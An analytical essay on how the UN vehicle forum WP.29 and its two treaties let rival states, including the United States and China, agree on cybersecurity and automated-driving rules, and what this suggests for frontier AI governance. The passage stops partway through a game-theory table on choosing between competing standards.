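# Why rival states agreed on safety rules for automated vehicles, and what carries over to frontier AI

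## The UN vehicle forum and its two treaties

A United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, with the backing of the United States, China, the European Union and Japan (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Some of these governments treat one another as strategic competitors and, on security grounds, restrict or ban each other's connected cars, which exchange data with outside networks.

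The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, usually known by its old committee number, WP.29, is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Governments use it to write technical rules for vehicles and their parts, mainly under two treaties, one from 1958 and one from 1998. A third, from 1997, covers inspections of vehicles already on the road. The June vote owes much to how the 1958 and 1998 treaties work, and in particular to how little a government gives up by voting yes.

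### From a European committee to a world forum

The UN set up UNECE in 1947 to help rebuild Europe, and during the Cold War it was one of the few places where East and West settled practical matters together. UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29)* (2019) traces the 1958 Agreement to the modest aim of letting vehicles cross European borders without each country repeating the tests. The treaty took effect on 20 June 1959 between only France and Sweden (United Nations, 1959). Hungary joined in 1960, West Germany in 1966, Poland in 1979 and the Soviet Union, whose place Russia later took, in 1987. States on opposite sides of a military confrontation were agreeing on vehicle parts long before anyone drafted a rule for driverless cars.

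Countries outside Europe joined the 1958 Agreement later: Japan in November 1998, Australia in 2000 and South Korea in 2004. WP.29 took the name World Forum at its March 2000 session. By 2019 the treaty had 56 parties and 149 rules, called UN Regulations. It is still growing. Overheid.nl's *Agreement concerning the Adoption of Harmonized Technical United Nations Regulations*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows Cambodia joining in February 2026 and Mongolia in April.

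WP.29 meets in March, June and November. Its sessions are public, and any UN member state may take part. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, leads the US delegation at the State Department's request, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Non-governmental organisations, including carmakers' associations, attend as advisers. They provide data and draft text, and sometimes pay for tests. They have no vote, because only government representatives sit on the committees that make the final decision.

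### How a proposal becomes a rule

A new rule starts as a written proposal to WP.29. A steering committee checks that it falls within the forum's remit, WP.29 adds it to the work programme, and one of six permanent working parties takes it on. Proposals on automation go to the Working Party on Automated/Autonomous and Connected Vehicles (GRVA), which WP.29 created in 2018 from its working party on brakes and running gear. The working parties rarely write the first draft themselves. They often give that job to an ad hoc committee called an informal working group, according to *UN Vehicle Regulations* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows the forum's work. The informal group sends its draft to GRVA, which sends it to WP.29, where every participant may comment. A committee of the parties to the relevant treaty then votes on it.

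The rules of June 2026 cover automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. Canada's delegate said the work had begun a decade earlier. In January 2026 GRVA approved two drafts, one for each treaty, and sent each to its own committee, according to the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In March the Japanese co-chair of the informal group told WP.29 that both drafts still contained passages in square brackets, which mark unsettled text, according to another report on GlobalAutoRegs. The group met once more, from 27 April to 1 May, and prepared amendments to both documents. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists both texts on the agenda for the session of 23 to 26 June.

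The forum can produce twin drafts because it separates a rule's technical content from its legal force. The working party deals with test methods and performance requirements. UNECE assigns three other matters to the "political jurisdiction" of the treaty parties: whether a government approves products in advance, whether it recognises foreign certificates, and when the rule starts to apply. The drafters put these in an annex. American and Chinese engineers can therefore agree on how to test a system while their governments continue to enforce the result in quite different ways.

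### What a yes vote commits a state to

| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Parties in 2019 | 56 | 38 |
| European Union, Germany, Japan, Russia | members | members |
| United States, China | outside | members |
| Product | UN Regulations | Global Technical Regulations (GTRs) |
| Vote needed | four-fifths of parties present and voting | no objection from any party present and voting |
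| If a party does nothing after the vote | the regulation enters into force for it | its own law stays as it was |
| Duty to accept other parties' approvals | yes, under the regulations it applies | none |

Under the 1958 Agreement, a new UN Regulation needs a four-fifths majority (United Nations, 2016, Appendix, Article 5). The European Parliament's *United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) 'Revised 1958 Agreement'* records that the threshold was two-thirds until the parties raised it in the treaty's latest revision. Japan had proposed the change, and Australia offered in 2014 to co-sponsor it, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

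Non-European members have a reason to like the higher threshold, because it means the EU needs more outside support to pass a proposal. The EU can cast the votes of all its member states, and it fixes a single position before each session, as it did for March 2026 in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026). If all 55 states in the 2019 membership were present, the EU would have needed ten votes beyond its own 27 under the two-thirds rule, and would need seventeen now. Its 27 votes are also more than enough to block any proposal.

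After the vote, the UN Secretary-General notifies the parties, who then have six months to object. If more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation does not take effect for any party (Article 1.2). Otherwise, it enters into force for every party except those that have given notice that they disagree or do not intend to apply it. A state can declare on joining that it will apply only some UN Regulations, or none; Cambodia attached a declaration under this clause. A party that already applies a regulation can stop after one year's notice. A majority can therefore pass a regulation over a government's objection but cannot impose it on that government. Acceptance is the default, however, so a state that wants to stay out must say so.

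The 1998 Agreement instead requires consensus, so one objection from a party present and voting blocks a GTR. An objector that does not explain its vote in writing within 60 days is counted as having voted in favour. These rules are in Annex B of the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998). Parties that abstain count as not voting, so a doubtful government can let a text pass without endorsing it. UN News did not name Russia among the supporters in June, but Russia is a party, and under the consensus rule it cannot have cast an effective vote against the GTR.

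A party that votes for a GTR must submit it to its normal process for making such rules and try to reach a decision "expeditiously" (Article 7.1), but it need not adopt the GTR. If it decides against adoption, it must notify the Secretary-General in writing, with its reasons, within 60 days (Article 7.3). If it has not decided after a year, it must report on its progress, and report again for each further year of delay. The treaty sets no final deadline and no penalty. A government that has adopted a GTR may later repeal it if it first gives notice and reasons.

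The American case shows how light this obligation is. In January 2026 NHTSA published the draft GTR for public comment and said the next steps were a vote, a domestic process, and a written explanation if the United States finds that it cannot incorporate the text. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, judged that the country "almost certainly will not" write the GTR into its regulations. Federal law requires American safety standards to be specific and objective, whereas the GTR calls for a structured argument from makers, backed by evidence, that their system is safe enough. China's delegate, by contrast, told GRVA in January about a national regulation that builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

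### One car in four markets

To see what the treaties mean in practice, suppose a manufacturer in Germany develops a new passenger car and wants to sell it at home and in Japan, China and the United States.

In Germany it needs *type approval*, a certificate that a government authority issues before sale. The manufacturer submits the type, and the authority or a laboratory it has designated checks it against each UN Regulation that applies. The authority must also confirm that the factory can keep producing cars identical to the approved one. Each approved item then carries a mark with the approving country's number (E1 for Germany), and the manufacturer itself certifies that the cars it produces match the approved type.

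Japan also belongs to the 1958 Agreement, which provides for *mutual recognition*. Where Japan applies the same UN Regulation, Article 3 obliges it to accept the German approval "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". Japan may keep its own national rules, but it must accept the UN approval as an alternative to them. For decades, mutual recognition covered only individual aspects of a vehicle, such as brakes or emissions. Since July 2018, UN Regulation No. 0 has allowed one approval for a whole passenger car, and states that apply it must accept approvals at its strictest level.

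Recognition of this kind means relying on a foreign authority's work, and the treaty provides a remedy when that work is inadequate. If Japanese officials find that cars approved in Germany break the technical requirements, they inform the German authority, which must withdraw the approval unless the fault is corrected within three months. That deadline can be extended once, by up to three months. Japan may stop sales in the meantime.

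China is not a party to the 1958 Agreement, so the German certificate has no legal standing there, and the manufacturer has to get approval through China's own system. If China has based a rule on a GTR, much of the engineering will carry over, because the requirements resemble those the car already meets.

The United States uses *self-certification*. The manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and starts selling them without applying for a certificate, and the regulator checks afterwards. Sidley wrote in March 2026 that no federal regulation on automated driving systems existed, so manufacturers had no standard to certify the driverless function against.

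### Why a second treaty was necessary

The United States could in principle have joined the 1958 Agreement. The treaty names self-certification as an alternative to type approval, and Australia is a party although it issues no type approvals, as its delegate reminded GRVA in January 2026. But a state that applies a UN Regulation must accept products certified by other governments, and if it issues no certificates itself, its own manufacturers must apply to a foreign authority to get the same benefit abroad. Australia has accepted these terms, but they are much less attractive to a country like the United States, with a large car industry and a legal system built on self-certification. A state such as China, which has its own approval system, faces a different problem, because it would have to accept foreign approvals in place of its own checks under any UN Regulation it applied.

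The 1998 Agreement removes the obstacle by leaving out mutual recognition. UNECE says it was designed this way so that countries that are "not ready or are unable" to take on reciprocal recognition can still help write the rules, however they enforce them. Japan, the United States and the European Community led the negotiations, and the United States signed first, on 25 June 1998. The treaty was to enter into force with five parties if those three were among them within fifteen months. The European Community missed the deadline by a few weeks, so a fallback clause raised the requirement to eight parties. Russia became the eighth on 26 July 2000. The agreement entered into force thirty days later, and China joined that October.

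The 1998 Agreement is the weaker of the two treaties. A GTR does not open any market by itself, and manufacturers benefit from it only to the extent that governments choose to copy it into their own law. But the 1998 Agreement is the only one of the two in which the United States, China, Russia and the European Union all have a vote, and a treaty with firmer duties probably would not have brought them all in.

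### The question for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and any agreement on safety rules for it would need many of the same governments. The comparison is meant to show whether the conditions that let rivals agree on driverless vehicles also hold for these models, or whether governments could create them. The treaty design would be easy to copy, because a vote that leads to a domestic decision, with a right to decline, is not specific to vehicles. It is less clear that copying it would achieve much. A government that declines a vehicle regulation mostly affects safety on its own roads, and others can still refuse its cars, so they can accept its decision. An AI model might do serious harm in countries that never approved it, for instance if someone used it to attack their computer networks. The state whose restraint matters most to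 its rivals could be the one that declines, which would give them less reason to restrain themselves.

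## The cybersecurity and automated driving rules that rivals adopted

A treaty can produce demanding rules even when it lets governments decline them. Between 2020 and 2026, WP.29 adopted six sets of rules that affect connected and automated vehicles. The first five are UN Regulations under the 1958 Agreement, so neither the United States nor China had a vote on them. Only the sixth, the GTR of June 2026, has the formal support of all four of the United States, China, Russia and the EU.

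| Rule | Subject | Vote in WP.29 | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | cybersecurity | June 2020 | 22 January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 156 | software updates | June 2020 | 22 January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 157 | automated lane keeping | June 2020 | 22 January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 171 | driver assistance | March 2024 | September 2024 |
| UN Regulation 185 | automated driving systems | June 2026 | end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object |
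| GTR No. 26 | automated driving systems | 24 June 2026 | no common date; each party decides |

### Hackers, updates and lane keeping

Regulation 155 covers cyberattacks on vehicles, and manufacturers must comply in two stages. First, the company itself must pass an audit by an approval authority, showing that it has a cybersecurity management system. This means documented processes for finding, rating and treating threats to its vehicles, testing the result, and watching for new attacks after sale. The processes must also cover risks from suppliers. The authority's certificate lasts at most three years.

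The manufacturer then applies for approval of a particular vehicle type. It assesses the risks to the whole vehicle, including its links to outside servers, and works through an annex of known threats and matching countermeasures. For example, an attacker might send the car false messages, so the vehicle must check the authenticity and integrity of what it receives. The manufacturer builds in the countermeasures and tests them, and the authority runs its own checks on a sample vehicle, but the regulation doesn't specify how hard a car must be to hack. After sale, the manufacturer keeps monitoring for attacks and reports to the authority at least once a year. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate.

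The EU made Regulation 155 compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024, and Japan applies it too. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car's electronics predated the rule and the company chose not to redesign them.

Regulation 156 applies the same two-stage method to software updates. The manufacturer must know which software version each vehicle runs, determine before every update whether it affects anything an authority has approved, and go back to the authority if it does. If an over-the-air update fails halfway, it must leave the car in a safe state. Without such a rule, a manufacturer could get a car approved and then substantially change it with an update.

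Regulation 157 was the first UN rule to let a car drive itself while the person in the driver's seat did something else. It originally covered only lane keeping at up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Germany gave the first approval under the regulation to Mercedes-Benz in December 2021. A June 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

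Much of Regulation 157 consists of numbers that a car either meets or does not. Suppose a slower car cuts in ahead. If its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > *v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where *v* is the difference in speed between the two cars. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 12 metres. With a longer gap a crash breaches the rule, and with a shorter one it need not. There is a similar requirement for a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. Such formulas suit a narrow task on a motorway, but engineers would need a great many of them to cover city driving.

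Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and brake but leave the driver in charge. Its introduction, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, states that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must monitor the road at all times. The annexes combine physical tests with principles for judging whether a manufacturer's simulations are credible. This combination was used again on a much larger scale in 2026. The EU also applies this regulation, and WP.29 adopted a further series of amendments to it in June 2026.

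### The votes and dates of June 2026

The GTR passed on 24 June 2026. The session report on GlobalAutoRegs lists twelve parties in favour: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, which did not block adoption under the consensus rule. India, also a party, appears in neither group.

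The parties to the 1958 Agreement voted separately on Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), which summarises a note by the UN secretariat, reports that the regulation was adopted but does not give the vote count. The treaty requires a four-fifths majority of the parties present and voting, so at least that share must have been in favour. The parties' committee also passed 92 amendments to older regulations so that rules written for cars with a human driver make sense for vehicles without a steering wheel.

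Published accounts disagree about when the new rules take effect. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, while *Shaping the standard* (2026), a statement by the European car-parts suppliers' association CLEPA, gave late 2026 or early 2027. The date for Regulation 185 follows from the United Nations depositary notice (2026). The Secretary-General sent the draft to the parties on 30 July 2026, and it will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. In early December 2026 the regulation was not yet in force anywhere. The GTR has been in the UN's registry since the day of the vote, but it binds manufacturers only where a government writes it into law.

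### What the 2026 rules require of a manufacturer

Both texts contain the same technical requirements. Sidley's description, the fullest public one, covers the January 2026 draft. Later changes to Regulation 185 mostly affected numbering and cross-references, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), though they also affected the fallback and data-recording provisions.

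A manufacturer must first declare the system's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to drive, which cover location, road type, speed, weather, light and traffic. It must also state whether the feature needs a *fallback user*, a person who takes over on request. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer by a company that sells vehicle security software, describes this distinction. If the fallback user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state, which the rules call a mitigated risk condition.

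The safety management system is the counterpart of the cybersecurity system in Regulation 155. It covers development, production and use on the road, with periodic internal and external audits. Under draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, auditors check ordinary organisational matters, such as whether there is a written safety policy, training plans, and evidence that the people who make safety decisions are qualified.

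The manufacturer then tests the system in simulation, on a closed track and on public roads. Simulation allows far more trials than the other two but is of little use if the virtual world differs from the real one. The manufacturer must therefore show that its simulation tools are credible and identify their limits.

All of this goes into the safety case, which contains the manufacturer's safety claims, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence. The case must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The behavioural requirements are general. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to reduce its severity. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers choose how to define that driver if they explain their method, and allows for "national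 specificities".

The assessor audits the management system, examines the safety case and may run confirmatory tests. Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs allows these tests inside the declared domain, at its edge or beyond it, and in simulation. If the system is in a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the system contributed, the manufacturer must also show before approval that it has dealt with the problem.

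After sale, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and revise its hazard analysis in light of them. Each vehicle must also carry a recorder, the *data storage system for automated driving*, that is protected against tampering and outputs data in standard formats. CLEPA objects that excessive recording would needlessly raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design.

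### One hazard from design to road

Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless taxi that operates in a city, day and night, at up to 50 km/h. The taxi must deal with hazards such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van after dark.

The company's safety management system should ensure that someone identifies this hazard early, takes responsibility for it and has the authority to delay the launch over it. The engineers then have to work out what the car can do. Suppose the car brakes at 7 m/s² and reacts in half a second. From 50 km/h, it needs about 21 metres to stop. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 35. If the pedestrian appears 25 metres ahead, only the taxi stops in time. At 15 metres, the taxi hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h, while the human driver hits them at 50 km/h, before starting to brake.

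If the sensors don't detect a person in dark clothing at night until the taxi is 12 metres away, the taxi can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 36 km/h or less. The company can fit better sensors, make the car slow down beside parked vehicles at night, or remove unlit streets from the declared domain. Under the rules, the company makes that choice and must defend it in the safety case.

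Its evidence would come from all three kinds of test. Simulation can vary the walking speed, the clothing, the light and the position of the van thousands of times. Track tests with dummies repeat some of these trials to check that the simulated braking and detection match the real car's. Driving on public roads shows how often people step out like this, and whether the car brakes for shadows. The assessor does not have to accept the company's selection of cases and can pick one that looks weak, such as a street where half the lamps are out.

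If the approved taxi later hits someone at night, the recorder should help establish whether the system was active and what happened around the impact, and the company reports the event and reopens its analysis. A regulator would prefer not to wait for a collision, and in October 2026 the European Commission submitted a paper, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, on warning signs that can precede one. The paper tested two of these signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American driving study. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Following distance would not help much with someone emerging from behind a van, however, so the taxi company would need indicators suited to its own hazards.

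A separate draft would address the same danger with a pass/fail night test, added to Regulation 152, which covers automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. As GlobalAutoRegs describes it, an adult dummy crosses in light of 19 lux, give or take 3, while the car approaches at 20 to 60 km/h. Any laboratory can repeat the test and should get the same result. However, the test gives little information about how the car would respond to a child, or on a street with a quarter of the light. The draft would enter into force in September 2028, followed by a transition of two or three years.

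### Why the drafters chose evidence over pass marks

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the new texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. One reason is that a driverless taxi meets a much wider range of situations than a lane-keeping system, and a manufacturer that knows the test in advance can tune its system to pass. Another is that some manufacturers now use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera image to steering command. Japan warned in a paper of October 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's decisions or find the cause of a crash. The adopted texts have no requirements specific to these systems, and Japan wants the group to consider some.

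This choice also suited a forum that leaves approval and enforcement to each government. The same safety case can go to a German authority before the car is sold, or stay with an American manufacturer until the regulator asks for it. An amendment to the GTR listed on GlobalAutoRegs replaced "approval authority" in one paragraph with "assessment", since the United States has no such authority for cars. Some inconsistencies remain, and Britain has since complained of misplaced references to self-certification.

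Because the rules rely on judgment, two competent authorities can read the same safety case and disagree. WP.29 had this problem with Regulation 155 and held workshops so that authorities would apply it consistently. It has set up a similar workshop for the 2026 rules, co-chaired by Canada, France and Japan, which first met on 15 October. The forum's working party has also submitted a long interpretation manual, GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document*, to the November session. An earlier draft was meant to explain the requirements without adding new ones, so an authority that reads a provision differently from the manual does not break any rule.

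The texts still need correcting. British officials reported in October 2026 that Regulation 185 contains requirements with no matching assessment and assessments with no matching requirement. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, with a European road safety group, pointed out that one clause could be read as requiring the car to start handing over control whenever the user asks, even if that person is unfit to drive. The European Commission wants manufacturers to have a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet at once. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring organisations, treats the rules as a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology". The drafting group has a mandate for three more years.

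Fixed tests work even less well for frontier AI than for vehicles, because nobody can list everything that people will ask a general-purpose model to do. That favours rules built on process and evidence. But the evidence in a vehicle safety case depends on a declared domain and a human benchmark, and a general-purpose model has no obvious equivalent of either. Some users will also try to defeat an AI model's safeguards, a problem that pedestrians do not pose for a car. Regulation 155 is the closer precedent because it was written for adversaries who adapt, and it requires continuing vigilance instead of proof that no weakness exists. It also depends on the manufacturer being able to repair the product after sale. A company can do this if it serves a model from its own computers. But a developer cannot withdraw or correct the copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone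 can download and run, so this part of the method fails for those models.

### What each government has to change

The GTR changes very little in US law. The United States has no federal regulation on automated driving, and NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long public consultation on 31 July 2026 and plans to issue the guidance in chapters, according to a paper on GlobalAutoRegs. The proposed chapters include safety management systems, safety cases and data reporting, which are also the main headings of the GTR. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would widen NHTSA's powers and replace the mixture of state rules with a federal framework. NHTSA's *Report to Congress* quotes a committee that wants new rules quickly so that the country does not "cede leadership to global competitors".

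China is going further than the GTR requires. TMTPost's *中国牵头制定的联合国自动驾驶系统全球技术法规获批发布*, a Chinese news report relaying information from the industry ministry, describes a mandatory national standard that was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026. The standard covers the core of the GTR and adds separate, more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not. It also prescribes uniform test scenarios, restoring some of the fixed testing that the GTR left out, and a safety case written for Europe may not be enough in China. The GTR sets minimum requirements, so governments may keep stricter rules.

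The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) had already laid down type-approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Regulation 185 adds mutual recognition with non-EU states. This is a serious commitment, because a state that accepts another's approval relies on the other authority's reading of a long and technical argument. In January, the Swiss delegate asked whether the regulation's requirements for the competence of approval authorities also apply to an authority that only receives another's approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it.

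Russia, as a party to both treaties, must opt out if it does not want Regulation 185 to apply there.

### Is the agreement shallow?

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a general doubt about agreements of this kind in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had observed that states keep most of their treaty commitments, usually without any threat of punishment, and concluded that enforcement matters less than people suppose. Downs and his colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to sign. If they mostly sign treaties that ask for what they would have done anyway, compliance will be high whether or not enforcement matters. They measured the *depth* of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because a state that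 gives up more has more to gain by cheating. Two countries that each trim a tariff slightly have little reason to cheat, but if they abolish their tariffs, each can gain a lot by quietly protecting an industry, and only a credible penalty will stop it.

By that measure the GTR is shallow. A party complies if it starts a domestic process and explains the outcome, so perfect compliance would be easy. The EU had its own rules four years before the vote, and the United States is very unlikely to adopt the text. China's case is harder to judge. Its standard follows the GTR closely, but Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) credits China with leading the drafting of the core contents and submitting dozens of technical proposals. Xinhua is a state agency and has reason to overstate China's part, but if the claim is even partly true, China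 may have agreed internationally to what it already intended to do at home.

Regulations 155 and 185 are deeper commitments. Regulation 155 forced cars off the European market, and Regulation 185 will require governments to admit driverless vehicles that they have not assessed themselves. But both belong to the treaty that the United States and China have not joined. This fits the theory rather well, because the firmer commitments are among states that trust one another's authorities, or at least have a procedure for when that trust fails.

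A defender of the GTR can accept all this and still argue that the agreement is worth having because common definitions and methods are useful before they bind anyone. In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the engineer Siddartha Khastgir argues that uniform requirements and testing will prevent the fragmented approaches that have confused developers and made extra work for them. His department contributed text to the guidance, so he is not a disinterested source, but the argument doesn't depend on him, since two regulators cannot compare safety records if they count different events. Agreeing on definitions takes work, even for a term like "road user". In May 2026 an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed that the term should include animals, some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the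 group postponed the question to its July meeting.

The best evidence for this view comes from cybersecurity. China had no treaty obligation to follow Regulation 155, but in August 2024 it issued its own mandatory standard, GB 44495-2024, which also requires a cybersecurity management system and adds specific technical requirements and tests. A companion standard, GB 44496-2024, covers software updates. Both have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and will apply to existing types in 2028. Within six years, a method written for one group of states thus became binding law in a rival outside the group. The American record over the same years is evidence against this view, since NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance for vehicles remains voluntary.

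Parties can also use the same terms but disagree about what they mean. All of them accept the competent and careful driver as the benchmark. But if each manufacturer may define that driver in its own way, with allowance for national conditions, a Chinese and a German safety case could both meet the standard on paper while allowing different levels of risk on the road. The interpretation manual and the workshops may narrow these differences, but nobody will know how far the parties agree until regulators have compared how they judge real safety cases.

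A GTR for frontier AI would be easy to sign and comply with, so by the argument of Downs and his colleagues, signatures and compliance would be weak evidence that it had changed what states do. It could still be useful if it settled questions such as what counts as a reportable incident or what a developer's safety argument must contain, and national regulators then copied the answers into law. The vehicle precedents suggest that regulators copy a rule when they already want one like it. China, for example, wanted a rule on vehicle cybersecurity and adopted a method that was ready to use. A common text gives a government that does not want to regulate little reason to start.

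## Access to markets as a reason to agree

Governments that distrust one another may still want common vehicle rules, because their companies sell cars in one another's markets. If two countries have different rules, a manufacturer that exports to both may have to design two versions of a part or a program, test them by different methods and get each approved separately. It must then maintain the versions separately for as long as the cars are on the road, since an update that is lawful in one country may not be in the other. Most of these costs are about the same for a thousand cars as for a hundred thousand, so the cost per car is highest in small markets and for slow-selling models.

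A common rule saves manufacturers from duplicating design work and, where the test methods match, much of the testing. They still need a second approval unless the 1958 Agreement's mutual recognition applies.

In November 2025, the European Commission asked EU governments to support a batch of WP.29 proposals, arguing that they would bring economies of scale and help the EU car industry compete. The EU had acted on the same argument in 2009, when it passed a law replacing more than 50 of its own vehicle directives with UN Regulations.

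Nearly all the trade in driverless cars is still to come. According to International Energy Agency figures reported by CTV News, private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States had about 8,000 vehicles combined in 2025. The agency expects between 700,000 and three million robotaxis worldwide by 2035. Manufacturers feared that a vehicle developed for one market could be shut out of another. Agreeing early was probably easier because few companies had fleets that a new rule would force them to rebuild.

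A car exporter can give up a small market if its compulsory rules are awkward, but it will usually redesign its cars to stay in a large one. After paying for the redesign, it would like other countries to require the same changes, and it has a reason to tell its own government so.

### How much each side sells abroad

The 2025 figures below show how much the main parties to the June vote depend on this trade. The registrations come from the *Economic and Market Report* (2026) by ACEA, the European carmakers' association. The export figures come from Gasgoo's *In 2025, China's Auto Exports Reach 8.324 Million Units* for China, FRED's *Exports of goods* (2026) for the United States, ACEA for the EU, and the Ministry of Finance's *Value of Exports and Imports* (2026) for Japan.

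| | New cars registered, 2025 | Exports, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 24.2 million | 8.3 million vehicles, worth $142 billion |
| United States | 12.8 million | $159 billion, including engines and parts |
| European Union | 10.8 million | 4.5 million cars, worth €148 billion |
| Japan | 3.8 million | 5.9 million vehicles, worth ¥17.6 trillion |

The export column mixes different counts, so it supports only rough comparisons. The American market also looks bigger on a wider definition. *December 2025 Market Beat*, from the US car dealers' association NADA, counts 16.2 million light vehicles.

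Japan and the EU have long depended on foreign car buyers. Vehicles make up 16% of Japan's exports, and the United States buys 30% of them by value. The EU exports more than a third of the cars it makes. China's dependence has grown much faster. In the first ten months of 2026 it exported over eight million passenger vehicles, up from 4.8 million a year earlier, while sales at home fell from 19.4 million to 14.5 million, according to the Associated Press' *China’s passenger car exports surge in October as domestic demand remains weak* (2026). Exports rose from a quarter of domestic sales to more than half in one year. A government whose carmakers rely this much on exports has a strong interest in what foreign regulators require.

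But common technical rules have not stopped these governments from raising other barriers. EU car exports to the United States fell by 21% in value in 2025, which ACEA attributes to American tariffs. Exports to China fell by 43% as Chinese manufacturers took over their home market, and that year the EU imported more than a million cars from China for the first time. The EU has since reached a deal with China to limit Chinese exports of hybrids. Common rules make it cheaper to build cars that meet several markets' technical requirements, but each government still decides how many to let in.

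### What happened when the EU enforced Regulation 155

Regulation 155 shows how a large market's rules can change what manufacturers sell. In the spring of 2024, shortly before the EU applied the rule to all new cars, several manufacturers dropped older models. Volkswagen dropped the Up, a small city car, and the Transporter T6.1 van, Kaufmann (2024) reported in *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models* for Deutsche Welle. Thomas Schäfer, the head of the Volkswagen brand, said that making the Up comply would have required a completely new electronic architecture, which would have been too expensive. The company gave a similar reason for dropping the van and added that its successors were already on sale. Mercedes-Benz reported no effect on its model range.

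Sources differ on how many models were withdrawn because of the rule. In July 2024 the data company S&P Global Mobility checked nine models named in the press and confirmed five: the Porsche Macan, Boxster and 718 Cayman, and the Audi R8 and TT. Volkswagen's statements about the Up and the T6.1 bring the total to seven, all from the Volkswagen Group.

S&P also estimated that bringing an existing model into line can easily cost more than $1 million, even for a very small car with few features. That figure looks like a minimum, since a million dollars would be a small sum for a car that sells in the tens of thousands, and Volkswagen spoke of "very high investments". It also covers only one regulation for one model, so it is a poor guide to what divergent rules cost the whole industry.

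An example with invented numbers shows why manufacturers withdrew some models and kept selling others. Suppose a redesign costs €40 million and the manufacturer earns €3,000 on each car. It has to sell about 13,300 of the redesigned cars to recover the cost. If the model sells 50,000 a year in the EU, that takes a little over three months. For a sports car that sells 4,000 a year, it takes more than three years, so if a replacement is due in two, the company is better off withdrawing the car.

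The rule also affected markets outside the EU, but unevenly. Porsche kept selling its older petrol cars in countries with looser rules, because it could go on making them unchanged. Britain had left the EU, but Autocar's *Cybersecurity regulations* predicted that most of the affected models would disappear there too, since manufacturers build relatively few right-hand-drive cars. The rule is likely to spread further through new designs than through old ones. S&P describes manufacturers moving to central computers with built-in security functions that satisfy Regulation 155, and a company that has designed such a computer into a car gains little by leaving it out for countries that don't require it.

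All this is hard to explain as protection for European industry. German carmakers were hurt first, and Hogg (2024) suggested in *Fortune* that Chinese brands might benefit. Manufacturers with newer electronics had less to redesign.

### Choosing a standard and slowing a race

Trade gives governments a reason to want the same rule, but each usually prefers the one its own companies already meet. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner studied how states divided up radio frequencies and satellite positions and set terms for telecommunications. He argued that they often agreed on the need to coordinate but fought over which workable arrangement to adopt.

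Suppose two states, X and Y, each choose between standards A and B. X's manufacturers already build to A and Y's to B. In each cell, the first number is the benefit to X and the second is the benefit to Y.

| | Y chooses A | Y chooses B |
|---|---|---|
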